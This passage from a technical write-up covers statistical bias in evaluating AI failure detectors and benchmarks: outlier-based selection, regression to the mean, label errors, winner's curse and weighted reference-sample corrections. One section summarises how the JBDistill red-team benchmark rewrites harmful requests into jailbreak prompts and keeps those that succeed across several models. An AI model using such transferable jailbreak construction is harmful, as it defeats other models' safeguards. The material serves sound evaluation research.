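The numerators are the true rates, and the denominators are below 1 if selection leaves out some failures and some non-failures. Measured recall is therefore too high and measured specificity too low, whatever the distribution of the scores. For example, if the detector flags 60% of failures, and 80% of failures score above $s$, measured recall is 75%. If it flags 5% of non-failures, and 20% of non-failures score above $s$, measured specificity is 75% instead of 95%. Cook proves this result as a lemma, but the explanation after the lemma reverses both directions.

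Since recall and the false-alarm rate both rise, AUC could increase or decrease. Cook shows that it decreases if the score and an unobserved propensity to fail have a joint normal distribution. An input fails when its propensity exceeds some threshold, and the correlation between score and propensity measures how good the detector is. An evaluator who labels only high-scoring inputs discards many non-failures that the detector correctly ranked at the bottom. The remaining inputs all have fairly high scores, so it is harder to distinguish failures from non-failures among them.

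Cook demonstrated the effect with data on 4,898 white wines that experts had rated. A classifier trained on two thirds of them to predict which were good had an AUC of 0.83 on the remaining 1,665. If the experts had only had time to taste the half that the classifier rated highest, the measured AUC would have been 0.60. In simulations for the working-paper version, Cook (2016) found that selection lowers AUC more for better detectors. Selecting the top half by the detector's own score lowered AUC from 0.590 to 0.553 for a weak detector and from 0.830 to 0.719 for a strong one.

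Whether AUC falls depends on the shape of the score distributions. For example, if the scores of non-failures follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and those of failures follow one with mean 3, AUC is 0.75 both before and after selection, at any cutoff. It stays the same because an exponential distribution keeps its shape when its lower part is removed.

### Selecting by a different score

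An outlier score is usually not the detector's own score, and Cook's simulations also cover selection by a second score. Each simulation drew 1,000 inputs, half of which failed on average, and kept the 500 with the highest second score. The strong detector's score correlated at 0.7 with the propensity to fail, which gives an AUC of 0.830 on a random sample. The table adds two columns derived from Cook's model, which show the share of failures among the selected inputs and the correlation between detector score and propensity among them.

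| Selecting score's correlation with the detector | Selecting score's correlation with the propensity to fail | Failures among selected | Detector's correlation among selected | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the detector's own score) | 0.7 | 75% | 0.51 | 0.719 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 56% | 0.70 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.863 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 75% | 0.84 | 0.936 |

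The last row should worry an evaluator most. Choosing test inputs by a score that predicts failure well and is unrelated to the detector makes a good detector look nearly perfect, even though such a score seems ideal for choosing them.

Cook attributes this rise to class skew, meaning that failures and non-failures are no longer equally common in the selected half. In this model, a given correlation does produce a higher AUC when one class is more common. (This does not contradict Fourure and colleagues, who add or remove anomalies without changing how the detector scores each class. Cook moves the threshold that defines a failure, which changes which inputs belong to each class.)

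However, skew can explain only a small part of the rise. If 75% of a random sample failed and the detector's correlation remained 0.7, Cook's model would give an AUC of about 0.84, so skew accounts for roughly 1 of the 11 points. The table also suggests that skew is not the main cause, because AUC falls when inputs are selected by the detector's own score, which produces the same 75% share of failures, and rises in the fourth row, where the share stays at 50%.

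Selection distorts a detector's measured accuracy mainly by reducing variation in the outlier score used to select prompts. Suppose failures have two causes, a dangerous topic and a manipulative format. The detector recognises only the topic, and the outlier score picks up only the format. In the full pool, the detector makes mistakes because it cannot detect format. Nearly all the selected prompts have a manipulative format, so topic determines most of the outcomes and the detector ranks the prompts well.

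A standard formula for selection from a normal distribution makes this exact. Call the detector's score $a$, the selecting score $b$ and the propensity to fail $p$. If selection removes a share $\kappa$ of the variance of $b$, the correlation between $a$ and $p$ among the selected inputs is

$$\rho'_{ap}=\frac{\rho_{ap}-\kappa\,\rho_{ab}\,\rho_{bp}}{\sqrt{(1-\kappa\rho_{ab}^2)(1-\kappa\rho_{bp}^2)}}.$$

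Selecting the top half gives $\kappa=2/\pi$ (here the circle constant), or about 0.64, and the formula then gives the fourth column of the table. Measured AUC increases with the values in that column. The numerator shrinks if the selecting score is related to both the detector and the outcome, because selection then removes differences that the detector used to rank inputs correctly. The denominator shrinks if the selecting score is related to either one.

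Another test of the explanation is to remove the skew. If the evaluator in the last row labelled the middle half of the ranking instead of the top half, failures would still make up 50% of the subset, but the selecting score would vary much less than in the pool. Cook's model gives this subset an AUC of about 0.95, higher than the 0.936 for the top half.

These directions might not hold for a real outlier score. McGuire (1986), in *The occurrence of an increase in correlation with explicit selection*, used a small dataset to show that a correlation can grow when people are selected on the predictor itself, and linked this to the selected group varying more than the full one. Outlier scores often have a long upper tail, so the top 5% may vary more than the whole pool. $\kappa$ would then be negative, and selecting by the detector's own score could raise AUC instead of lowering it. An evaluator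 can compare the two variances without labels.

AUC also does not show how selection affects a detector's performance at a fixed cut-off. Cook's strong detector has a recall, specificity and precision of about 75% at a cut-off that flags half the pool. Selecting by the unrelated score that predicts failure lowers recall to 67% but raises specificity to 99%, because selected inputs can fail even when the detector's score is low. Selecting by a score that the detector partly follows but that does not predict failure, as in the fourth row, raises recall to 91% but lowers specificity to 58% and precision to 69%, although AUC rises. This case plausibly describes a detector that gives false alarms on anything unusual.

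### Comparing detectors and correcting AUC

Selection can also change which of two detectors looks better. Cook and Rajbhandari (2018), in *heckroccurve*, give an example with 1,000 cases and two ratings. On the full data, rating A had an AUC of 0.88 and rating B had 0.76. On a selected half, A had 0.75 and B had 0.78, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A team choosing between two detectors on such a subset could easily pick the worse one.

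Cook's correction tries to recover the full-data AUC by modelling the selection. The evaluator first standardises the detector's scores, using the mean and standard deviation of the whole pool. When the detector's own score determined the selection, the model gives the probability that an input with score $a$ fails as

$$P(\text{failure}\mid a)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho a-p^*}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

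where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\rho$ is the detector's correlation with the propensity to fail and $p^*$ is the threshold for failure. The evaluator finds the values of $\rho$ and $p^*$ that make the observed labels most likely, and then draws the ROC curve that those values imply for the whole pool. This can work because selecting on $a$ does not change how often inputs with a given $a$ fail. If another score made the selection, the likelihood must also describe how that score relates to the detector and to the outcome.

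On the wine data, the correction raised the AUC estimate from 0.60 to 0.81, close to the true 0.83, even though the classifier's scores were clearly not normally distributed. The method also estimates the positive rate, since its estimate of $p^*$ implies that about 71% of the wines were good. In the simulations with a second selecting score, the corrected AUC averaged 0.829 or 0.830 in every condition when the method could use that score. When it could not, the estimate for the unrelated, predictive score was 0.854. Evaluators who compute outlier scores should therefore keep them for the whole pool.

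In Cook and Rajbhandari's example, the method gave 0.88 for rating A and 0.78 for rating B, which restored the true order. But they note that nobody has thoroughly explored how it performs when its assumptions fail. The simulated data came from the model that the correction assumes, so the wine data are the only real test. Like extrapolating a trend from the selected subset, the method can also miss a type of failure that rarely scores above the cut.

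### The direction of the bias by type of selection

Selection can also favour inputs that are hard or easy for the detector. When Corbin and colleagues mostly kept cases near their model's decision boundary, recall, specificity and precision all fell from 75% to 63%, and AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.68. When they mostly kept cases far from the boundary, recall, specificity and precision rose to 85% and AUC rose to 0.91. Ordinary use of a model can also select for hard cases. They simulated a hospital model that advises doctors not to order laboratory tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, only the unpredictable tests produce labels, and measured AUC can be up to 20% too low.

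The table below compares these types of selection. The row for the detector's own score assumes that the evaluator labels every flagged input, and its AUC entry assumes normally distributed scores. The two rows for other scores use Cook's model with a cut-off that flags half the pool.

| What the selection favours | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, whatever the detector's score | Unchanged | Unchanged | Too high | Too high | Unchanged |
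| Inputs that the detector itself scores highest | Too high | Too low | Unchanged | Too high | Too low |
| High values of a score that predicts failure but is unrelated to the detector | Too low | Too high | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| High values of a score that the detector partly follows but that does not predict failure | Too high | Too low | Too low | Too high | Too high |
| Inputs that are hard for the detector | Too low | Too low | Too low | Too low | Too low |
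| Inputs that are easy for the detector | Too high | Too high | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| Outliers in the running example | Too high | Too low | Too high | Too high | No scores to rank |

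## When selection and measurement share information

Choosing test inputs by a detector's own score distorts its measured accuracy because the evaluator uses the same score to pick the inputs and grade the detector. Other overlaps are harder to notice. A chance fluctuation can put an input into the subset and also raise its result. The outlier score may come from the tested model or a closely related one. A wrong label can look like a failure, and an evaluator may try several scores and report only the most striking subset. A reference sample, drawn at random from the inputs that the score did not select and then labelled, corrects only some of these errors.

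### Noise that enters both the selection and the result

Language models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so one response is a noisy measure of how often a prompt fails, meaning that it draws a harmful response. If 900 of 1,000 prompts fail 10% of the time and the other 100 fail half the time, a team that runs every prompt once will get about 90 + 50 = 140 failures. If the team keeps those 140 prompts as its test set, all of them failed in the first run, but only about 90 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.5 = 34 of them, or 24.3%, will fail in a second run, even though neither the model nor the prompts have changed. The rate falls because about 90 of the selected prompts fail only 10% of the time and were selected because they happened to fail in the first run.

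This is regression to the mean. Write a reading as a true value plus noise that averages zero and is independent between runs. Two readings of the same prompt then have only the true value in common, so their covariance equals the variance of the true values. Dividing it by the variance of a single reading gives their correlation:

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

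If the pool's mean is $\mu$ and the first reading is $x$, the best straight-line prediction of the second is

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}}=\mu+r\,(x-\mu).$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.14, the failure probabilities have a variance of 0.0144, and a single outcome has a variance of 0.1204, so $r$ is about 0.12. For a prompt that failed once, $x$ is 1 and the prediction is 0.14 + 0.12 × 0.86, or 24.3% again.

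Psychologists run into this problem when they look for unconscious learning in people who score at or below zero on an awareness test. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) simulated 200 people whose awareness and performance correlated at 0.28. The quarter with the lowest awareness scores averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on awareness, but only 0.34 below it on performance. Measurement errors roughly cancel over a whole group, but not in a subgroup chosen for extreme scores, because errors in one direction helped put people in it.

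Noise in an outlier score can cause this bias when the score comes from the response, for example from its perplexity, and reviewers then label that same response. If odd responses are more often harmful, the labels will overstate how often the selected prompts fail. If a team computes the score from the prompt alone, noise makes the selection less precise, but the labels still describe the selected prompts correctly. A team that only wants to know how many of its recorded responses are harmful can also ignore this bias, because its pool consists of those responses.

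Fixing the problem requires rerunning the selected prompts as well as drawing a reference sample. In a fresh run, the 860 unselected prompts would produce about 106 failures and the selected prompts about 34, which adds up to 140 per 1,000, the true rate of 14%. A team that estimates the 106 from a reference sample but adds the 140 failures it already recorded gets 246 per 1,000, or 24.6%.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, shows the effect in practice. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it, or had done worse than guessing on a multiple-choice version. On the finished benchmark, GPT-4o still scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers and warn against reading small changes near zero as progress.

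Formulas can replace some of the remeasurement. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of methods for health research, describes several that use the correlation between repeated readings to shrink an extreme reading towards the population mean. An evaluator must still measure some inputs twice to estimate that correlation, and those inputs should not all come from the top of the ranking. *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments*, which concerns measurements of gene activity, found that rechecking only the top-ranked results was less accurate, and recommends sampling across the whole range.

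### How noise made ImageNet-v2 harder

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. To find out whether years of reuse had made its test set too easy, a group led by Benjamin Recht built a new one, ImageNet-v2, by repeating the original procedure. Classifiers were on average 11.7 percentage points less accurate on it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this drop to regression to the mean.

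Recht's group wanted the new images to be as easy to recognise as the old ones. It asked about ten crowd workers per image whether the picture matched its label, and called the share who said yes the image's selection frequency. It then chose images from the photo site Flickr whose selection frequencies matched those of the old images. But ImageNet's makers had already filtered the old images for agreement, while the Flickr candidates were unfiltered search results. A Flickr image with a measured selection frequency of 75% is therefore probably a less clear picture on which the workers happened to agree, while an old image with the same measured frequency is probably clearer than that figure would normally mean.

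Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads each time and look rigged. No analysis of those ten flips can show that it is fair, but flipping it ten more times almost certainly will.

They also work out a simple case exactly. Suppose the true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a Beta($\alpha,\beta$) distribution, a standard family of curves for proportions, and those of the old images follow Beta($\alpha+1,\beta$). After matching on the answers of $n$ workers, the true frequencies of the new images follow the mixture

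$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the unfiltered candidates get 29% of the weight with ten workers per image and 9% with forty. Adding workers reduces the bias, but no finite number of workers eliminates it.

To measure the bias in the real data, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets of images to new workers, 40 per image. The new images had scored slightly higher than the old in the original measurements (73% against 71%), but they scored lower when remeasured (80.7% against 85.2%). Comparing classifiers on images with equal remeasured frequencies reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty answers per image still contain some noise, so they tried two further corrections. The jackknife, which estimates bias from how a result changes when one worker's answers are left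 out, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5.

The last figure depends on the model's assumptions, but even the simplest adjustment removes half of the drop. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as it should if noise is the cause. The remaining 3.6 points could come from differences between workers, changes over the years in what workers accept as a match, or a real difference between the images.

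Exposing this error required measuring the chosen images again, because the question was whether the two chosen sets were equally easy. A random sample of rejected Flickr images would only have shown how accurate classifiers are on the candidates in general.

### Choosing inputs with the tested model or a relative

Surprise adequacy scores are computed from the activations of the network under test, so selecting inputs by these scores favors inputs that are unusual for that network. This can make comparisons with other models unfair. Suppose models A and B each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 prompts, and the 500 prompts with the highest scores for A include 150 of A's failures and 60 of B's. A then fails on 30% of the selected prompts and B on 12%, although both fail on 10% of the full pool.

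A reference sample can correct this if the team runs both models on it. The team can then estimate how many of the other 9,500 prompts each model fails. The actual numbers are 850 for A and 940 for B, and adding the estimates to the known failures gives a failure rate of about 10% for each model. Users of a published benchmark usually can't do this, because its makers release only the selected inputs. These users have to trust that the makers selected the inputs using models other than the ones being compared.

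Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much it matters which model selects the test examples. Their filtering method, AFLite, turns each example into a vector with a chosen "adversary" model, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, and discards the examples that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats these steps until few easy examples remain. They filtered the test sets of four language tasks with each of 18 adversaries, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

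Stronger adversaries produced harder test sets for almost every model. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Chance explains part of this, since a few answers can reorder models that all score close to guessing. But whenever a tested model shared a pretrained base with the adversary, it dropped several places unless it was one of the weakest, and none of these models rose.

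Human-written test questions showed signs of the same effect. ANLI, another collection of sentence pairs, was written by people trying to fool a particular model, called the adversary. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most models scored near chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary to measure how hard such a dataset is. AFLite uses labels to find examples that classifiers get wrong, so it targets the adversary's mistakes more directly than an outlier score does. A score that doesn't use labels may well cause less unfairness, though the mechanism is the same.

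Selecting prompts with several models and testing them on others reduces this problem. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jailbreak Distillation* to build a red-team benchmark called JBDistill. They used existing attack methods to rewrite 200 harmful requests into a large set of candidate prompts, then tried the candidates on four small development models. One version of the benchmark keeps the 500 prompts that succeeded against the most development models. These prompts had an average attack success rate of 81.8% on ten models not used to build the benchmark, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts drawn at random from the same candidates.

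The prompts therefore exploit weaknesses that many models share. In a wider test, ten of 13 held-out models had a higher attack success rate than the development models' average, but one development model, Llama 2 7B, refuses unusually often and lowers that average, which weakens the evidence. Removing a model family from development is a better check. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama or the Gemma models, attack success on four held-out models from those families fell by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The drop was negligible for three of them, but for a heavily defended Llama model the rate fell from 7.0% to 5.6%, a loss of a fifth of its measured failures.

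However, using held-out models does not make the selected prompts a fair sample. The 28.7-point difference from random selection is the same kind of bias as in the running example, and here the random draw corrects for it. Selection also made it harder to tell models apart. Confidence intervals were clearly separate for 87% of model pairs on the random prompts, compared with 71% on the selected prompts. Rankings changed little between versions of the selected benchmark, but they may still differ from the ranking on unselected prompts.

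### Wrong labels among the apparent failures

Suppose a classifier with two possible answers gives the wrong one on 2% of 10,000 inputs, and 1% of the labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier will disagree with the label on about 198 inputs where the classifier is wrong and about 98 where the label is wrong, so about a third of the apparent failures are label errors. This share grows as the classifier improves. If it fails on only 0.5% of inputs, about two thirds of the apparent failures are label errors.

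Berrada and colleagues found this in SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They examined the sentences on which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had the highest loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. A loss above 5 means a probability below 0.7%. The label was wrong for 75% of the 45 sentences with a loss above 5, and for 67% of the 136 with a loss above 3. Their method of choosing inputs had worked when a smaller model guided the choice, and had estimated performance badly only with a large one. Removing the 136 sentences from a pool of 10,000 corrected this failure.

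This result applies to outlier scores only by analogy. Loss depends on the label, so a wrong label directly raises the loss of a model that predicts the right answer. An outlier score does not depend on the label, so selecting high-scoring inputs will pick up extra label errors only if people find unusual inputs harder to judge. That is plausible for prompts in rare languages or text full of odd characters, but the SST-2 figures do not test it. Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, but their data do not test it either, because AFLite also uses labels.

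Errors can be far more common in tests that are difficult for models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to recheck questions on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the question, the reference answer or the grader was at fault in 148 of 152 cases. One automatic grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on those questions rose from 19.0% to 48.9%.

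Rechecking only the apparent failures creates its own bias, because it can find labels that wrongly count against the model but not those that wrongly count in its favour. The corrected score may therefore be too high. This kind of rechecking can also favour the model whose failures prompted it. Before Ansari and colleagues audited the benchmark UGPhysics, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. Afterwards, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%. Ansari and colleagues changed the grading for both models, which may explain the reversal. But they also dropped flawed questions that they had found only among those GPT-5.6 Sol failed, which would help GPT-5.6 Sol most.

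Labels in a reference sample can also be wrong, so the sample does not solve the problem. In the running example, 190 of the 9,500 unselected prompts fail. If reviewers mislabelled 1% of responses in either direction, a random sample would give an average estimate of 281 failures. Each error in a sample of 500 also changes the estimate by 19, because each sampled prompt represents 19 in the pool. The team therefore needs to recheck labels in both groups, including some for responses that seemed harmless. The second reviewer should not know the first verdict or which group a prompt came from.

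When an answer can be derived, deriving it again independently is a stronger check than getting a second opinion. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a screen that uses this check on problems that models persistently fail, and only three problems passed. A problem counts as evidence of a limit on ability only if its reference answer can be derived again independently or several leading models converge on it, and if neither a formatting mismatch nor an ambiguous question explains the disagreement.

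### Trying many scores and reporting one

An evaluator can choose among many embeddings, layers, distance measures and cut-offs. Suppose a team tries 20 outlier scores that are all unrelated to failure, in a very large pool where 10% of inputs fail, and labels the top 100 inputs for each score. If the subsets barely overlap, their failure rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the highest rate will be about 16% and the lowest about 5%. A team looking for a score that finds failures would report the highest rate, and a team that wanted to show its system was safe could report the lowest. Both rates would be correct for the labelled inputs, but neither score would find failures among new inputs better than random selection.

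Real scores also differ for reasons other than luck, so an evaluator who chooses among them can distort the result even more. In the film-review comparison described earlier, LSA made the Transformer look better than it was and DSA made it look far worse, so an evaluator could give either impression by reporting only one of them.

Language model leaderboards have the luck problem on a large scale, because the top model leads partly by happening to suit the test questions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this "winner's curse". They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks from a benchmark, found the winner on each, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to match the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 programming tasks, they estimated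 that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

They checked the method by picking the winner on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Averaged over benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. In simulations with two nearly tied candidates, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that confidence intervals for the winner contained the true value up to 5.2 percentage points less often than they should. Both works concern choices among models or other candidates, but the same arithmetic applies to outlier scores and cut-offs.

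To claim that a score finds failures well, a team needs to test it on inputs that played no part in choosing it. The team can split the pool at random before labelling anything, compare scores on one half, and label the chosen score's top inputs in the other. Comparing their failure rate with that of a random reference sample from the second half shows how much better the score does than chance.

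A reference sample is enough to estimate the pool's failure rate, however many scores the team has tried. The team already knows how many of the labelled inputs failed, whatever its reason for labelling them, and a random sample from all the remaining inputs gives an unbiased estimate of the failures among them. This works only if the team keeps every label in the calculation, including those collected for scores it later abandoned, and draws the sample after it has finished trying scores. If it draws several reference samples and reports the estimate it likes best, the result is biased again.

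## Correcting the result with a random sample of unselected inputs

### What the labels can show without a reference sample

As explained earlier, the 500 selected labels in the running example show only that the pool's failure rate is between 1% and 96%. The team also has the detector's flags for all 10,000 prompts, which limit what the detector's accuracy could be. Alonzo describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that considers every possible number of failures among the unlabelled flagged cases and among the unlabelled unflagged ones. Each combination implies a recall and a specificity, and together these pairs form the "test ignorance region". In the running example, 150 flagged and 9,350 unflagged prompts have no labels, which leaves these ranges:

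| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 96% | 2.9% |
| Recall | 1% | 96% | 50.7% |
| Specificity | 58% | 99% | 98.2% |
| Precision | 28% | 75% | 45.9% |

Precision depends only on flagged prompts, so the team could determine it exactly by labeling 150 more prompts. The failure rate and recall also depend on the 9,350 prompts that are neither unusual nor flagged. Those are too many for the team to label, but it can label a random sample of them.

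### Weighting the sample

Suppose the team draws 500 of the 9,500 unselected prompts at random and labels the responses. Each unselected prompt had a 1 in 19 chance of being drawn, so each sampled prompt has a weight of 19. The selected prompts have a weight of 1 because the team labeled all of them. Since 2% of the unselected prompts fail, the sample contains about 10 failures, and the detector flags about 3 of them.

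| | Selected (weight 1) | Sampled (weight 19) | Estimated total in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 | 100 + 190 = 290 |
| Failures flagged | 90 | 3 | 90 + 57 = 147 |
| Non-failures flagged | 80 | 5 | 80 + 95 = 175 |

The corrected failure rate is 290 out of 10,000, or 2.9%, and the corrected recall is 147 out of 290, or 50.7%. Specificity is 98.2%.

Without the weights, the team would count 110 failures among its 1,000 labels and report a failure rate of 11%, almost four times the true rate. It would also report recall of 93 out of 110, or 85%. Both figures overweight outliers, which make up half of the labels but only 5% of the pool. Using the random sample alone would also be wrong, because its 2% failure rate describes only the unselected prompts.

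### The standard error

Let $n$ be the number of selected inputs, $m$ the size of the reference sample and $p$ the failure rate among the unselected inputs. The team labelled every selected prompt, so only the estimate of $p$ has sampling error. A single random label has variance $p(1-p)$, and averaging $m$ labels divides this by $m$. Drawing without replacement reduces it a little further, by the factor $1-m/(N-n)$. The unselected inputs make up a share $1-f$ of the pool, so

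$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta)=(1-f)\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac{m}{N-n}\Big)\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}=0.95\sqrt{0.947\times\frac{0.0196}{500}}\approx 0.0058 .$$

That is about 0.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 4.0%. Because the sample contains only ten failures, a Wilson interval, which need not be symmetric, is safer. It runs from about 2.0% to 4.5%.

On their own, the 500 outlier labels are about as useful as one random label, but they are more useful alongside a random sample. A simple random sample of 500 from the whole pool would have a standard error of 0.73 points, and adding the outlier labels reduces that error by about a fifth. Using all 1,000 labels on a simple random sample would reduce it to 0.50 points, but would find only about 29 failures instead of 110.

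The recall estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. We get this by replacing $y_i$ with $y_i(d_i-R)$ in the calculation above and dividing the result by $\theta$, where $d_i$ is 1 if the detector flags input $i$ and 0 otherwise. One more missed failure in the sample would add 19 failures to the estimated total and lower estimated recall from 50.7% to 47.6%.

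These intervals are for the failure rate on the 10,000 prompts in the pool. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) distinguishes this target from the average over a wider population the pool came from. If the pool were a random sample of future requests, the standard error for the future failure rate would be only slightly larger, at 0.60 points instead of 0.58. No weighting within the pool will correct for differences between the pool and future requests.

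### Why the weights remove the bias

The calculation above is an example of a general two-group estimator. With $S$ for the selected subset and $Q$ for the reference sample, it estimates the total number of failures as

$$\hat T=\sum_{i\in S}y_i+\frac{N-n}{m}\sum_{i\in Q}y_i .$$

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two survey statisticians published in 1952, extends this to designs in which every input has its own inclusion probability $\pi_i$, for example one that rises with the outlier score. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the evaluator labels input $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

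$$\hat T_{\text{HT}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the samples that the design could produce equals the true value. The proof takes one line, because only $I_i$ is random and its average is $\pi_i$:

$$E[\hat T_{\text{HT}}]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E[I_i]\,y_i}{\pi_i}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i .$$

Setting $\pi_i=1$ for selected inputs and $m/(N-n)$ for the others gives the two-group formula. The proof requires no assumption about how failures relate to outlier scores, whereas Cook's correction for selection depends on a model of how the scores and outcomes are distributed.

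The proof requires every $\pi_i$ to be above zero. An input with $\pi_i = 0$ can never be labeled, so the estimator cannot count it as a failure. If an evaluator labels only the 500 inputs with the highest outlier scores and finds 100 failures, the estimate is 100 whether the rest of the pool contains no failures or thousands.

The same proof works for any total, including the number of flagged failures. But recall is a ratio of two estimated totals, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so the recall estimate can be biased. If the sample contains few failures, the 90 flagged failures among the outliers dominate the estimate, and estimated recall is high. With no failures in the sample, it would be 90%. The bias in the running example is about +0.8 points by a standard approximation. This is small compared with the standard error of 10 points, and it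 shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows.

### The Begg–Greenes formula

Medical researchers often have to correct recall after doctors have already decided whom to examine. The usual method comes from Begg and Greenes (1983). In the terms used here, let $N_1$ and $N_0$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged inputs in the pool, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of the *labelled* inputs in each group that fail. Then

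$$\hat R=\frac{N_1p_1}{N_1p_1+N_0p_0}.$$

The numerator estimates the number of flagged failures, and the denominator estimates the total number of failures. The formula assumes that labelled and unlabelled inputs with the same flag fail equally often, which is true if labelling depends only on the flag and chance. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". More general versions allow labelling to depend on other recorded information, if the calculation accounts for it.

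*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have disease. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have disease. Counting only biopsied patients gives a recall of 50 out of 55, or 91%. The formula applies the disease rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. It estimates that about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have disease, so the corrected recall is 57%.

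The same formula overcorrects when applied to the 500 selected prompts in the running example. It estimates recall at 37% instead of the true 51%, and its denominator implies a failure rate of 4.6% instead of 2.9%. This happens because labelling depended on the outlier score as well as chance, and outliers fail at different rates from other prompts with the same flag. Among unflagged prompts, 3.0% of the outliers fail, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

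The team recorded the outlier scores, so strictly speaking, labelling depended only on recorded information. But using the scores would mean calculating $p_1$ and $p_0$ separately for selected and unselected prompts, which is impossible without labels for some unselected prompts. With a reference sample that provides those labels, the team can estimate the failures among flagged and unflagged prompts in each group and add them up, which again gives a recall of about 51%.

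The corrected result can still be very imprecise if the sample contains few missed failures. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding disease in 2 instead of 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%, and finding it in none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% received the definitive examination, mostly those with high test scores. The true AUC was 0.750 and the corrected estimates averaged 0.758, so the method had little bias. But the middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, which is about as precise as a study of only 100 patients in which everyone was examined.

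To correct an ROC curve, an evaluator can weight each labelled input by $1/\pi_i$ when computing recall and the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. Alonzo recommends a "doubly robust" version that also uses a model to predict which cases are positive. This version gives the right answer in large samples if either the inclusion probabilities or the predictions are right. An evaluator who drew the reference sample knows the probabilities, so the large-sample result is right even if the predictions are poor.

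### Reducing the error with automated labels

Weighting alone does not use other information about the unlabelled inputs. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) explains that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator can therefore be inefficient when other recorded data predict the outcome well. In AI evaluations, one example of such data is an automated judge's verdict, which is cheap enough to collect for the whole pool.

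Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines these verdicts with a random sample of human labels. Write $\hat y_i$ for the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator labels a simple random sample $Q$ of $m$ inputs from the whole pool, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in Q}(y_i-\hat y_i).$$

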